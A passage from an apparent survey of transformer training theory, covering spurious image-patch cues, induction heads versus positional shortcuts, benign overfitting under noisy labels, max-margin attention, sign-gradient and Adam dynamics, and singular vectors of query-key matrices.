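But a patch outside the box isn't necessarily spurious. A keyboard is good evidence for a space bar, and the box in some pictures of rapeseed fields contains only a few of the plants. For a subset of images, the researchers replaced the boxes with exact outlines of the objects, which usually changed the indices by less than 0.05. Removing one patch at a time can also miss features that several patches share. If a watermark covers two patches, the model may still recognise it when one of them is missing.

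Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to classify breast masses in mammograms. In some images, the influential patches were outside the breast area, for example in fatty tissue of the chest.

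## Copying by content or by position

The spurious cues discussed so far were in the content of a token or an image patch, such as a newspaper's name or a plant background. A token's position can also mislead a model. If the answer always appears in the same position in the training texts, a model can learn to look there and ignore the words.

An induction head copies by content rather than by position. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again, the head attends to the token after the first "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace". Elhage and colleagues described such heads in 2021, and many researchers have since studied them as a basis for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without further training. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) also reports heads that copy whole lexical units instead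 of single tokens. According to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, though, other components matter more than induction heads for some in-context learning tasks.

### Two rules that fit the same data

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studies when training produces an induction head and when it produces a positional shortcut. In its task, a trigger token appears twice in each sequence. A random answer token follows the first trigger, and the model must predict that token after the second. All other tokens are random and irrelevant.

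In training, the number of tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. If this number is ℓ, the first trigger is at position ℓ + 1, the answer at ℓ + 2 and the second trigger at T = 2ℓ + 3, so the answer is always exactly in the middle. For example, when ℓ = 3, these positions are 4, 5 and 9. A model can therefore reach full training accuracy either by copying the middle token or by finding the earlier trigger and copying the token after it.

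The two rules copy from different positions when the gaps are unequal. With gaps of one and five tokens, the second trigger is still at position 9 but the answer is at position 3, so the positional rule copies an irrelevant token from position 5. Kawata and colleagues count a model as generalising out of distribution only if it ranks the right answer first for every pair of gaps that fits within the maximum length.

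The model has a single attention layer with a query-key matrix and a value matrix. Each token's embedding is the sum of three perpendicular concept directions, without noise:

- pₖ for its position k,
- e_v for its own identity v,
- b_u for the identity u of the token just before it.

The position directions are spurious here. The useful direction is b_w, which marks a token as coming right after trigger w.

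### What one step writes into the query-key matrix

Both matrices start at zero. Training takes one step on the value matrix and then one on the query-key matrix, the same output-first order as in the symbol task.

During the first step, every token has the same attention weight. Sequences with the answer k contain, on average, one more k than other sequences, and one more token right after a k. The value matrix therefore learns to raise the probability of k when the layer attends to a k or to a token right after one.

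In the second step, the covariance rule raises the scores of the tokens that now help most with the right answer. These are the answer itself, at position ℓ + 2, and the token after it, at ℓ + 3. Their position directions are the same in every sequence with this gap, and the answer always contains b_w. The answer's identity changes from sequence to sequence, so its contributions are spread thinly over the whole vocabulary. For one trigger and one gap length, the query-key matrix becomes approximately proportional to

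(1/T) · (p_{ℓ+2} + p_{ℓ+3} + b_w)(p_T + e_w)ᵀ.

The first bracket contains the directions that draw attention to a token. The second contains the directions that the last token, which is the second trigger, uses to attend to that token. The factor 1/T appears because each token received only 1/T of the attention before the step.

Multiplying out the brackets gives a positional part and a content part:

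- positional: (1/T) · (p_{ℓ+2} + p_{ℓ+3}) p_Tᵀ
- content: (1/T) · b_w e_wᵀ

The positional part makes a token at position T attend to the middle of the sequence, whatever tokens are there. The content part is an induction head, which makes trigger w attend to tokens that come right after w anywhere in the sequence. The two remaining products mix position and content. One makes the trigger attend to fixed positions, and the other makes position T attend to tokens after the trigger. Kawata and colleagues leave both products out of their explanation but keep them in the proof.

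Now let the gap vary between sequences, with probability q_ℓ for length ℓ. The gradient is the average over all lengths, so the two parts become

Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/T_ℓ)(p_{ℓ+2} + p_{ℓ+3}) p_{T_ℓ}ᵀ + (Σ_ℓ q_ℓ/T_ℓ) · b_w e_wᵀ,

where T_ℓ = 2ℓ + 3. A gap of 3 links position 9 to positions 5 and 6, while a gap of 4 links position 11 to positions 6 and 7. These links don't reinforce each other, even though both include position 6, because they start from different final positions. The link from trigger w to the token after w is the same for every gap, so all sequences with this trigger strengthen it.

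Increasing the number of triggers has the opposite effect. With m equally common triggers, each appears in 1/m of the sequences, so each content link is 1/m as strong. The positional links are the same for all triggers, so they do not weaken.

### The max-sum ratio

The strongest positional link has a strength of max q_ℓ/T_ℓ, and the content part has a total strength of Σ q_ℓ/T_ℓ. Kawata and colleagues replace T_ℓ with ℓ, which changes their ratio by at most a constant factor, and define the max-sum ratio as

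R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ).

If all training sequences have the same gap, R is 1. If the gaps range from 1 to 10 and are equally common, the largest term is 1 and the sum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93 (the common factor of 1/10 cancels), so R is about 0.34. For gaps from 10 to 19, R is only about 0.14, although there are again ten lengths. A gap of 1 counts ten times as much as a gap of 10, whereas a gap of 10 counts less than twice as much as a gap of 19. With K different lengths, R can never be below 1/K. (For gaps from 1 to 10, the exact weights 1/(2ℓ + 3) would give 0.22 instead of 0.34.)

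The leading terms of the scores show when the content part exceeds the positional part. For gap ℓ in a test sequence with unequal gaps whose total length occurred in training, the middle token's score is proportional to (q_ℓ/T_ℓ)(1 + 1/m), where the 1/m comes from a mixed product. The right token's score is proportional to (q_ℓ/T_ℓ + Σ q/T)/m. The term q_ℓ/(T_ℓ·m) occurs in both and cancels. Ignoring a smaller contribution from the neighbouring gap length, the right token therefore scores higher if q_ℓ/T_ℓ is less than 1/m of Σ q/T.

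With a single gap length and ten triggers, for example, the middle token's score is 1.1 and the correct token's is 0.2, in the same units. The second step is so large that the softmax gives almost all the attention to the wrong token.

Theorem 5 gives two thresholds for R, both of order 1/m. The trained model generalises out of distribution if R is below the first threshold, and fails on some sequences if R is above the second. The thresholds can differ by a constant factor, and the theorem doesn't cover values of R between them. It assumes exact gradients, a vocabulary that is large relative to the sequence length and the number of triggers, a small step on the value matrix, and a very large step on the query-key matrix. In the proofs every gap has at least four tokens, so the calculation for gaps from 1 to 10 only illustrates R.

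The shortcut does the most harm at total lengths that occurred in training. If a test sequence has any other total length, no positional link starts from its last position, so only the mixed product from the trigger to fixed positions competes with the content part. By the same formula, the right token then scores highest if R is below about one half. The paper's proof of failure uses a sequence whose total length occurred in training.

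### The cost of diverse training data

Widening the range of gaps is an inefficient way to lower R if short gaps remain common. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K grows only like log K, so the required number of lengths K grows exponentially with the number of triggers. Starting from longer gaps helps, but the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length. For ten triggers, the table compares three training distributions that bring R to 0.1 or just below, assuming the threshold is exactly 1/m.

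| Training gaps | Average of ℓ² |
|---|---|
| 1 to 12,367, equally common | about 51 million |
| 10 to 26, equally common | 348 |
| 1 to 10, probability proportional to ℓ | 55 |

Proposition 8 shows that the last distribution is the most efficient by this measure. It makes q_ℓ/ℓ the same for all ten lengths, so no positional link is stronger than the others. A gap of 10 then occurs in 18% of sequences and a gap of 1 in 2%.

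This optimum accounts for the computation per sequence but not for how many sequences training needs. Theorem 6 proves the same kind of transition for a finite training set. For a vocabulary of size N and K equally common gap lengths, it requires on the order of N³K/m² examples for the query-key matrix, up to logarithmic factors. The value matrix requires on the order of N⁵K/m², divided by the square of the average of 1/ℓ. More gap lengths therefore require more data, and making all gaps ten times as long raises the value-matrix bound a hundredfold.

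These bounds are sufficient conditions and probably far from tight. For one of the paper's experiments, with 16 token types, two triggers and gaps from 3 to 8, the value matrix bound is about 38 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, but 8,192 were enough for the content part to dominate.

### Does the transition appear in experiments?

The trained query-key matrix in that experiment shows both parts. When every gap was 3, it had a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a comparatively weak link for the triggers. When the gaps ranged from 3 to 8, R fell from 1 to 0.27, and the positional links were weaker and spread over many positions, while the trigger link was as strong as before.

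Kawata and colleagues also varied the shortest and longest gaps in training between 3 and 15 and tested each model on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. The total lengths of these sequences had all occurred in training, so the test covers the harder case. Accuracy tended to rise as the longest gap increased, and models with more triggers needed a wider range of gaps, as predicted. The step size for the value matrix was 1,000, although the theorem requires it to be at most of order 1, so the transition doesn't seem to depend on that condition.

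The models' mistakes also fit the theory. Some models copied the middle token. Others copied the token at the position where the answer appears when the training gap is shortest, regardless of the sequence's length. The mixed product from the trigger to fixed positions explains this second error, because its strongest link usually comes from the shortest gap. Both errors became rarer as the range of training gaps widened.

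To test more ordinary training, the researchers used a three-layer transformer with feed-forward layers and updated all weights together with AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimiser. They left the previous token out of the embeddings, so the model had to find that information itself. They used one trigger and gaps ranging from 4 to 40 tokens. Again, more varied gaps led to higher accuracy on unequal gaps and fewer positional errors, but the transition was less sharp.

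Adam may partly explain why the transition was blurred. It adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, so a parameter with a small gradient can move almost as fast as one with a large gradient. The weakening of the positional links depends on their smaller gradients, so Adam could partly undo it. Kawata and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the change in architecture could also have contributed.

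In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained eight-layer transformers to copy a block of tokens after a delay. They kept the context length fixed at 256 tokens and tested delays that were absent from training. Models trained on a wider range of delays did better on unseen ones, but the improvement was smaller than the increase in range. The results neither show nor rule out a minimum diversity of training delays below which models don't generalise.

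Performance also depended on how the model represented positions. Models without explicit position information usually did best, and those with RoPE, the method used in many large language models, did worst. Kawata and colleagues' theory covers only the case where each absolute position has its own direction, and they list shortcuts based on relative positions as an open question.

### One large step and a ready-made clue

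In the theorems, a single training step sets the balance between the two parts. It multiplies whatever advantage one part has in the first gradient, and no later step can correct it. Real training continues beyond this step, and a model can change its strategy. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), small transformers first relied on a fixed position, but later training displaced this shortcut. With two layers, two heads and strongly imbalanced data, 77% of runs eventually generalised.

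That displacement depended on a gradient that worked against the shortcut. Such a gradient is much weaker in Kawata and colleagues' training data, because the middle token is always the right answer. Once a model copies that token reliably, learning to find the trigger would lower the loss very little. Training in the three-layer experiment stopped once accuracy on familiar data exceeded 90%, so the experiment doesn't show how the balance between copying by content and by position would change with longer training.

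The other simplification is that each token's embedding includes the previous token. Without this, a single attention layer could hardly solve the task. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) proves this for a standard version of the induction task. If tokens carry no information about their predecessors, one layer with the usual kind of score finds the right position among T tokens with probability at most 1/(T − 2), or about 1% for 100 tokens. The best such a layer can do is avoid the earlier copy of the query token and guess among the rest.

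Transformers normally need two layers for an induction head. A head in the first layer copies information about the previous token to each position, and a head in the second layer uses it to find a match. Matching by content therefore depends on the first layer learning to copy, whereas a positional shortcut can use the position information in the input from the start. The theorem assumes that the model is given the previous token, which removes this disadvantage and may make induction heads look easier to learn than they are. Reassuringly, diversity still helped in the three-layer experiment, where the model was not given the previous token. The assumption is also less artificial for some newer architectures, such as Mamba, which mix information about previous tokens directly into the current one.

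### Learning the first layer as well

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model with two attention layers that has to produce the information about earlier tokens itself. In the paper's data, each token depends on its "parents", which are tokens at fixed distances before it. The rule linking parents to the next token changes from sequence to sequence, so the model must infer it from the current sequence.

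Heads in the first layer attend only by relative position and copy earlier tokens to each position. A feed-forward layer selects a subset of these copies. The second attention layer then attends to earlier positions whose selected tokens match those at the current position, and averages the tokens that occurred there. Chen and colleagues call this a generalised induction head. When each token's only parent is the token directly before it, this is an ordinary induction head.

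Chen and colleagues prove that gradient flow on the exact average loss approaches this mechanism for long sequences. Training has three separate stages. The feed-forward layer first learns which subset to use, then the heads concentrate on the tokens in that subset, and finally the second layer's scores grow. They report similar results in simulations that train everything at once.

The selected subset may leave out some parents. A larger subset gives more information about the next token, but exact matches become rarer. In the simplest case, where all combinations of tokens are equally common, adding a parent is worthwhile only if it multiplies a measure of information about the next token by more than d, the number of token types. The trained model can therefore lack a feature that is part of the true rule.

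The proof also requires the first layer to be almost finished before training begins. Each head must already attend most to its own distance, by a margin that the theorem specifies. With three heads and a window of three tokens, every head must start with about 99% of its attention on its own distance. The theorem is therefore a better explanation of how the model selects among copied tokens than of how the heads learn to copy.

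Chen and colleagues' model also cannot learn a positional shortcut, such as attending to the middle of a sequence, because its second layer compares only the copied tokens and has no access to their positions. The theorem shows that a two-layer model can learn to match by content, but not that it would do so rather than learn an equally accurate positional rule. Kawata and colleagues analyse which of the two a model learns, but their model doesn't have to learn the first layer. They name training both layers together as a next step.

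Experiments with trained two-layer models support part of this account. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), one first-layer head copied the previous token and another copied the token before that. The second layer attended mainly to places where the preceding context matched, but also to partial matches. The generalised induction head, in contrast, counts only exact matches on its selected subset.

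## Training data with wrong labels

Every training answer in the copying tasks was correct, but real datasets contain wrong labels. A model with enough parameters can learn these too, by memorising the noise in the mislabelled examples.

A model can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict new examples about as well as possible. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and they call it harmful overfitting when the model predicts new examples poorly.

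### One signal token among noise tokens

*Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (Magen, Shang and colleagues, 2024) studies the single-query model with output weights w and query vector q. Each example has one signal token and T − 1 noise tokens. The signal token is μ₊ in the positive class and μ₋ in the negative class, and these two vectors are perpendicular and have the same length ‖μ‖. The noise tokens are Gaussian, perpendicular to both signals, and about √d long, where d is the dimension. A fraction p of the training labels are flipped. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is ‖μ‖/√d.

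The projections of w and q onto the signals and onto each training example's noise vector ξᵢ determine what the model does. The signal projections affect every example, including new ones. The projections onto ξᵢ affect almost only example i, because noise vectors from different examples are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions.

Training starts from zero, so the first gradient step changes only w. With step size η and n training examples, w then gives the following outputs for single tokens, up to sign:

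- signal token: η(1 − 2p)‖μ‖² / (4T)
- noise token i: ηd / (2Tn)

The signal of each class occurs in half of the examples, while each noise vector occurs in only one. The ratio of the two outputs is therefore n·SNR²·(1 − 2p)/2, where the factor 1 − 2p appears because mislabelled examples contribute with the opposite sign. The quantity n·SNR² compares a weak signal shared by many examples with strong noise unique to each example, and it appears in most of the results below.

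### Two gradient steps

In one experiment, Magen and colleagues used 200 examples with two tokens each, 40,000 dimensions, signals of length 30 and 5% wrong labels. The table shows three kinds of example over the two steps. The values come from the gradient formulas, simplified by assuming that all noise vectors are exactly perpendicular and have length 200. Each output is multiplied by the example's label (the correct label for the new example), so a positive number means the model's output agrees with that label.

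| | Clean training example | Mislabelled training example | New example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of signal token, step 1 | 2.53 | −2.53 | 2.53 |
| Output of noise token, step 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | about 0 |
| Output of model, step 1 | 1.89 | −0.64 | 1.27 |
| Attention on signal token, step 2 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Output of model, step 2 | 2.43 | 2.60 | 1.60 |

After the first step, the model has learned the signal, and its predictions differ from the wrong labels. In the second step, q moves for the first time. By the covariance rule, each example shifts q towards the token that more strongly supports its label. This is the signal token in a clean example and the noise token in a mislabelled one, because there the signal token supports the other class.

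The second step also enlarges the mislabelled examples' noise projections in w, but with equal attention on both tokens, a mislabelled example would still have an output of −0.08. It fits its label only because the model now gives 95% of the attention to its noise token. A new example does not contain that noise vector, so the memorised part of q and w hardly affects it, and the signal token determines the answer.

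Each mislabelled example moves q about 15 times as far along the signal as a clean example does, in the opposite direction, because its error is larger and its two tokens differ more in output. The 5% of examples that are mislabelled therefore cancel more than three quarters of the clean examples' effect on q. If 10% were mislabelled, their effect would outweigh that of the clean examples, and q would turn slightly away from the signals. By the same calculation, the model would still classify new examples correctly without q aligning with the signal, because w responds to the signal and the noise tokens contribute almost nothing.

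Magen and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that, with high probability, two training steps are enough to fit every training label, while the error on correctly labelled new examples approaches zero as n and d grow. The signal-to-noise ratio must equal c/√n with c at least 6(T − 1), and d must exceed a multiple of n²·log n/p². The theorem also requires a small fraction of wrong labels, a fixed number of tokens, and a step size within 2% of a particular value. In the experiment, c was only about 2.1, below the required minimum of 6, but benign overfitting still occurred after two steps. With a smaller step size, benign overfitting took about 150 steps, and the model again learned the signal before it fitted the wrong labels.

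For c = 6 and T = 2 tokens, the theorem guarantees at least 97% attention on the noise token in mislabelled examples, but only about 2% on the signal token in clean ones. If the theorem's other constants are allowed to depend on c, the bound for clean examples rises to 1/T, or 50% here.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends this type of result to training on deliberately altered images. It bounds the test error on both ordinary and altered images when n·SNR² is at least of constant order and the alterations are smaller than the signal by a logarithmic factor. In the first stage of training, the value projection on the signal outgrows those on the noise while the query and key products stay the same size, so the output weights again learn first.

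### Where attention points late in training

We can infer little about long training from two steps. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) analyse what happens to q when training continues with w fixed. In each example, the best token is the one with the highest y·(w·x), the output in favour of the label y. The loss keeps falling as attention on this token approaches 1, but softmax never quite reaches 1, so q grows without limit and only its direction can converge.

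A short calculation shows which direction is best. Suppose that q has length R and that the selected token's score exceeds a competitor's by R·g. The competitor then keeps attention of about e^(−Rg) relative to the selected token. For large R, the competitor with the smallest g causes most of the remaining loss, so the best direction makes the smallest gap as large as possible. Equivalently, it is the direction of the shortest q for which

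q·(x_selected − x_other) ≥ 1

for every competitor in every training example. This is the same problem that a support vector machine solves when it looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, except that here it separates selected tokens from the others.

The solution depends on the competing tokens as well as the selected one. If the selected token is a unit vector c and its only competitor is blank, q points along c. If the competitor is a perpendicular unit vector c′, q points along c − c′, and its alignment with c is only 0.71. Attention on c approaches 1 in both cases, so q can select a concept almost perfectly even when it is only moderately aligned with that concept's direction.

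Tarzanagh and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the parameters with the lowest loss for a given length R converge to this direction as R grows, if each example has a single best token. Gradient descent does not always find this direction. Theorem 2 guarantees convergence from any starting point only for a single training example in which all tokens except the best one are equally bad. In general, gradient descent can settle on tokens that are only better than their closest competitors, and which ones it settles on depends on the starting point.

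### Why the threshold is about 1/√n

The max-margin direction describes which training tokens the model selects, but not whether the selection works on new data. Magen and colleagues answer this question for their data by studying a rule that picks, among all w and q up to given lengths, the pair with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest value of label times output in the training set. They consider this rule roughly comparable to long training with weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, but they do not prove that training reaches the pair it picks.

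Their proof compares the solution with a particular selection: the signal token in every clean example and one noise token in every mislabelled example. The length of w shows why this selection wins. If q is long enough for attention to select single tokens, w needs to give each selected token an output of at least 1 for its label. For the two signals together, this takes a squared length of 2/‖μ‖². Each memorised noise token adds 1/d, so the total is 2/‖μ‖² + pn/d. The model could also ignore the signals and memorise all n examples, with a squared length of n/d. The first option has the shorter w, and so the larger margin, when

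SNR² > 2 / ((1 − p)n).

Theorems 8 and 10 make this precise for two versions of the rule. If the SNR exceeds a constant times 1/√n, d is large compared with n², and few labels are wrong, the solution fits every training label. Its error on new data approaches p, the lowest possible rate when a fraction p of the new labels are also wrong.

Theorem 12 covers the opposite case, where the SNR is below a constant times 1/√n. The rule then still fits the training set but misclassifies at least one in 16 correctly labelled new examples. Magen and colleagues therefore call the condition on the SNR both necessary and sufficient. The necessity proof applies only to the max-margin rule on two-token inputs, so it does not rule out that gradient descent could stop at a better solution when the signal is weaker.

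In gradient descent simulations with five tokens and 10% wrong labels, the boundary between good and poor test accuracy was near SNR² = 2.1/n. The calculation above gives 2.2/n. The agreement may be partly luck, since gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the max-margin solution.

### When only attention can fit the labels

In Magen and colleagues' model, both w and q memorise noise. In *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) train only the attention parameters and keep the output weights fixed at values that already distinguish the two classes. This resembles fine-tuning methods that adjust only a small part of a pretrained model. Because the output weights are fixed, the model can fit a wrong label only by attending to a token that already supports that label.

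In their data, one token has the full signal of the true class, and several others have a weak copy of it. One "confusing" token has a weak copy of the other class's signal, like a mild compliment in a negative review. All of these tokens also contain noise, and the rest contain only noise.

Theorem 4.1 covers two cases, depending on how SNR² compares with 1/n. If SNR² is much larger, at some point in training the model fits the clean examples but none of the wrong labels, and predicts new data well. If SNR² is much smaller, at some later point the model fits all labels, including the wrong ones, and still predicts new data well. The theorem requires few wrong labels, a small step size, a fixed number of tokens and small random starting weights. When the noise has variance 1, the signal's length must also be at least of order d^(3/8), up to a logarithmic factor.

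This seems to contradict Magen and colleagues' finding that a small SNR leads to harmful overfitting. But their max-margin rule also sets the output weights, and can set them so that they don't respond to the signal at all. Here, the output weights always respond to the signal, so the attention layer only has to learn to attend to it.

In clean examples, the signal and the memorised noise both increase the relevant token's lead in attention score over the other tokens. As attention concentrates on this token, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the lead, so the lead eventually grows only logarithmically with time. In mislabelled examples, the relevant token first loses attention, and the confusing token then gains it more slowly because its signal is weak.

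The projection of the trained query on the class signal grows at least as fast as n·SNR² times the logarithm of time. When n·SNR² is small, this guarantees that the signal stands out from the noise in new examples after a time proportional to exp(1/(n·SNR²)). Reducing n·SNR² from 0.2 to 0.1 raises this factor from about 150 to 22,000. Fitting the training labels does not take exponentially long. Sakamoto and Sato connect this difference with grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. But their lemma gives only a lower bound on the signal projection, so it does not rule out the signal standing out sooner.

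Their simulations used 20 training examples with eight tokens and 20% wrong labels. The third column is computed from their settings.

| Dimension | Signal length | n·SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The first row shows harmful overfitting, but the theorem does not cover this case because the signal is shorter than the required d^(3/8), about 24. The middle row shows benign overfitting, but with n·SNR² above 1. In the last row, the model fitted exactly the 80% of examples with correct labels. The theorem describes limiting behavior and doesn't locate the boundary exactly. Its benign case also requires n to be much smaller than the fourth root of d, which for 20 examples means far more than 160,000 dimensions.

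Sakamoto and Sato also took pretrained image and text models, reset the last attention layer and trained only this layer on data with 10% wrong labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training loss stayed close to zero, and test accuracy rose from 88.5% with 20 training examples to 91.4% with 1,000. On AG-news, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the model also fitted the labels, but test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6%. The researchers regard the MNIST result as closer to benign overfitting and the AG-news result as a sign of harmful overfitting. The experiment compares training-set sizes rather than clean and noisy labels, so it doesn't show how much the wrong labels lowered accuracy.

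Wrong labels can also occur in a prompt. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports experiments in which a transformer receives labelled examples and must label a new one. When only labels in the prompt were wrong, some form of benign overfitting appeared in nearly every setting, though it took longer to appear in higher dimensions. When the answers used for training were wrong too, higher dimensions could make predictions collapse unless the signal also became stronger.

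### What happens when updates keep only the sign

All these theorems assume gradient descent or a max-margin rule, but most transformers are trained with Adam. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Sign gradient descent is a simplified version of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount η, up or down, according to the sign of its gradient.

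Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, analyse sign gradient descent on a self-attention layer with separate query, key and value matrices and a fixed linear layer on top. Each example has a signal token yμ, where y is the label and μ has a single nonzero entry, and a noise token with s random nonzero entries. The data contain no wrong labels, so the noise comes only from the input, and the model could classify every example correctly without memorising the noise.

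Taking the sign of each gradient entry removes the advantage the signal has under gradient descent. A noise vector occurs in one of n examples, so its contribution to the average gradient is divided by n, but dividing a number by n does not change its sign. One step therefore changes a weight vector's projection on the signal by η‖μ‖, and its projection on a noise vector by η times the sum of the absolute values of the noise vector's entries. This sum can be much larger than the noise vector's length, because many small entries add up.

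The paper's main simulation uses 20 training examples, a signal of length 1, and noise vectors that each have 80 nonzero entries and a length of about 2. Under gradient descent, the output weights' projection on the signal initially grows about five times as fast as their projection on a noise vector. Under sign gradient descent, the noise projection grows about 12 times as fast as the signal projection. The ratio would be about 14 if no two examples had nonzero noise in the same entries.

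### Four stages

Li and colleagues divide the training process into four stages. The step numbers below come from this simulation.

1. In the first two steps, the value weights pick up the noise of the training examples, while the query and key weights barely change.

2. Up to step 10, the query and key projections on each noise vector come to have the same sign. The researchers counted 2,000 pairs of a neuron and a training example. The two signs differed in 965 pairs at the start and in only 33 at step 10.

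3. Up to step 40, the query and key projections on the signal start to grow. Their signs depend on a majority vote among the noise projections, so the memorised noise determines which way the weights move along the signal.

4. After step 40, the noise token's attention to the signal token falls rapidly towards zero. The query and key noise projections that point the other way then reverse and match the sign of the query's signal projection. The signal token also stops attending to itself later on, and all attention goes to noise.

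The value weights move first here as well, but towards noise. Theorem 3.2 shows that training loss then falls exponentially, so the number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε grows only as log(1/ε). But test loss stays above a positive constant. The final value weights have a large projection on every training noise vector and a very small one on the signal.

Test loss can be high even when most answers are correct, because it also penalises correct answers with low confidence. Li and colleagues show in an appendix that the error rate depends on the size of the starting weights. If these are small enough, the weak signal projection still outweighs the noise in a new example, and almost all answers are correct. With larger starting weights, the answers are close to random guesses.

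The theorem also assumes extremely strong noise, with noise vectors at least on the order of n² times as long as the signal. This makes n·SNR² at most on the order of 1/n³, far below the threshold at which Magen and colleagues' max-margin rule already fails. The theorem alone therefore cannot show that taking signs causes the failure, and the evidence that it does comes from the comparison with gradient descent.

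In the simulations, where the noise was much weaker, attention had almost settled by step 600 under sign gradient descent and Adam but was only beginning to change under gradient descent. Gradient descent had a small gap between training and test loss. The researchers also used the three methods to train models to distinguish handwritten threes from sevens, with random noise added to the outer 7 pixels on each side of the image. Gradient descent had the lowest test loss at every noise level, and Adam performed about as poorly as sign gradient descent when the noise was strong.

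This comparison isn't entirely even, because gradient descent ran for 500 passes through the data with a step size adjusted to the noise level, while the other two methods ran for 200 passes with one fixed step size. All three still reached a training loss below 0.05. Li and colleagues point out that gradient descent often fails to train real transformers well, so its advantage on these simple tasks does not make it a better choice for language models. Adam also differs from sign gradient descent in the fourth stage, when its memory of earlier gradients can prevent the late reversal of the query noise.

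### Smaller batches

Both the theorem and the digit experiment use the full training set for every update. Ordinary training uses small batches, which can reverse the result. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a two-layer convolutional network, without attention, on similar data. The noise part of each example also contains a weak copy of the signal with the wrong sign, so a network that fits the noise learns the signal with its sign reversed.

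When each batch contains a constant fraction of the training set, Adam fits all training examples, but its test error is at least about 50%. With sufficiently small batches and a little weight decay, it still fits them all, and its test error approaches zero.

This happens because the signal appears in every batch, but a particular example's noise appears in only one batch per pass through the data. If a pass takes 100 batches, the gradient for that noise comes almost entirely from weight decay in the other 99. This term is tiny, but Adam rescales it to a step of nearly full size, which pushes the noise projection back towards zero. With large batches, the same rescaling amplifies the noise.

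In experiments on CIFAR-10 with two standard convolutional networks, test error rose sharply once the batch size passed a certain point. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some modern image networks train well with large batches despite the theory. It is still an open question whether small batches would also stop the attention layer in Li and colleagues' model from memorising noise.

Networks trained with full-batch Adam do not always memorise first. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) used full-batch Adam to train networks that generate new samples from a distribution. The networks first produced good samples without copying any training examples and began to memorise only later. The same happened with stochastic gradient descent, but Adam reached both phases in far fewer steps. Memorisation began after a time proportional to the number of training examples, so a larger training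 set left more time to stop training before it started.

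## Looking for the same alignment in trained language models

In the solvable models, researchers can measure alignment because they chose the concept directions themselves. Nobody knows the concept directions of a language model trained on text, so researchers have looked for substitutes in the trained weights, the statistics of the training text and the model's hidden states.

### Reading directions from a query-key matrix

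The score between two tokens depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, the query-key matrix Ω. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple terms,

Ω = Σₖ σₖ uₖvₖᵀ.

The left singular vectors uₖ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the right singular vectors vₖ. The singular value σₖ is the strength of term k. If token r attends and token s is a candidate for its attention, their score is, up to scaling,

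Σₖ σₖ (uₖ·r)(vₖ·s).

A term is large only if r has a large component along uₖ and s has a large component along vₖ. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when uₖ and vₖ coincide with concept directions.

In the induction head of Kawata and colleagues, the singular vectors of the query-key matrix may or may not match the useful directions. For one trigger w, the content part of the matrix has a single pair of singular vectors, e_w for the trigger and b_w for the token after it. With one trigger and one gap length, the full matrix also has a single pair, but its vector on the side of the attended token is (p_{ℓ+2} + p_{ℓ+3} + b_w)/√3 if the three directions have length 1. The alignment of this vector with the useful direction b_w is only 0.58, because it also contains p_{ℓ+2} and p_{ℓ+3}, which belong to the positional shortcut.

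### A toy model with known concepts

Franco and colleagues first tested the idea in a toy model whose tokens are sums of 20 concept vectors in ten dimensions. The model learns these vectors together with the query-key matrix. The loss penalises both errors in reading the concepts back from a token and differences between the head's attention and a target pattern that the researchers set. In the simplest pattern, tokens with one particular concept attend to tokens with another.

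After training, Ω had one large singular value, whose singular vectors aligned with the two concept vectors. These concept vectors had also become perpendicular to the other 18. In a larger version with 100 concepts in 50 dimensions, the target contained 20 pairs of different strengths, and all 40 concept vectors in those pairs aligned with singular vectors.

Theorem 1 gives the exact direction for a single pair. If the columns of X are the concept vectors that can occur in the attending token, and x₁ is the one that matters, then

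u₁ is proportional to (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁.

When the concept vectors spread evenly over all dimensions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix and u₁ points exactly along x₁. Otherwise, u₁ can deviate from x₁. For example, with two concepts in two dimensions, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives u₁ = (0.8, −0.6), which has an alignment of 0.8 with x₁ and is perpendicular to x₂. This deviation from x₁ keeps the head from responding to x₂.

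Real concept vectors are probably uneven in this way. Franco and colleagues estimated how uneven they are in the language model GPT-2, then imposed the same range on the toy model's concepts and trained only the head. The average cosine between singular vectors and concepts stayed above 0.75 even near the upper end of the range.

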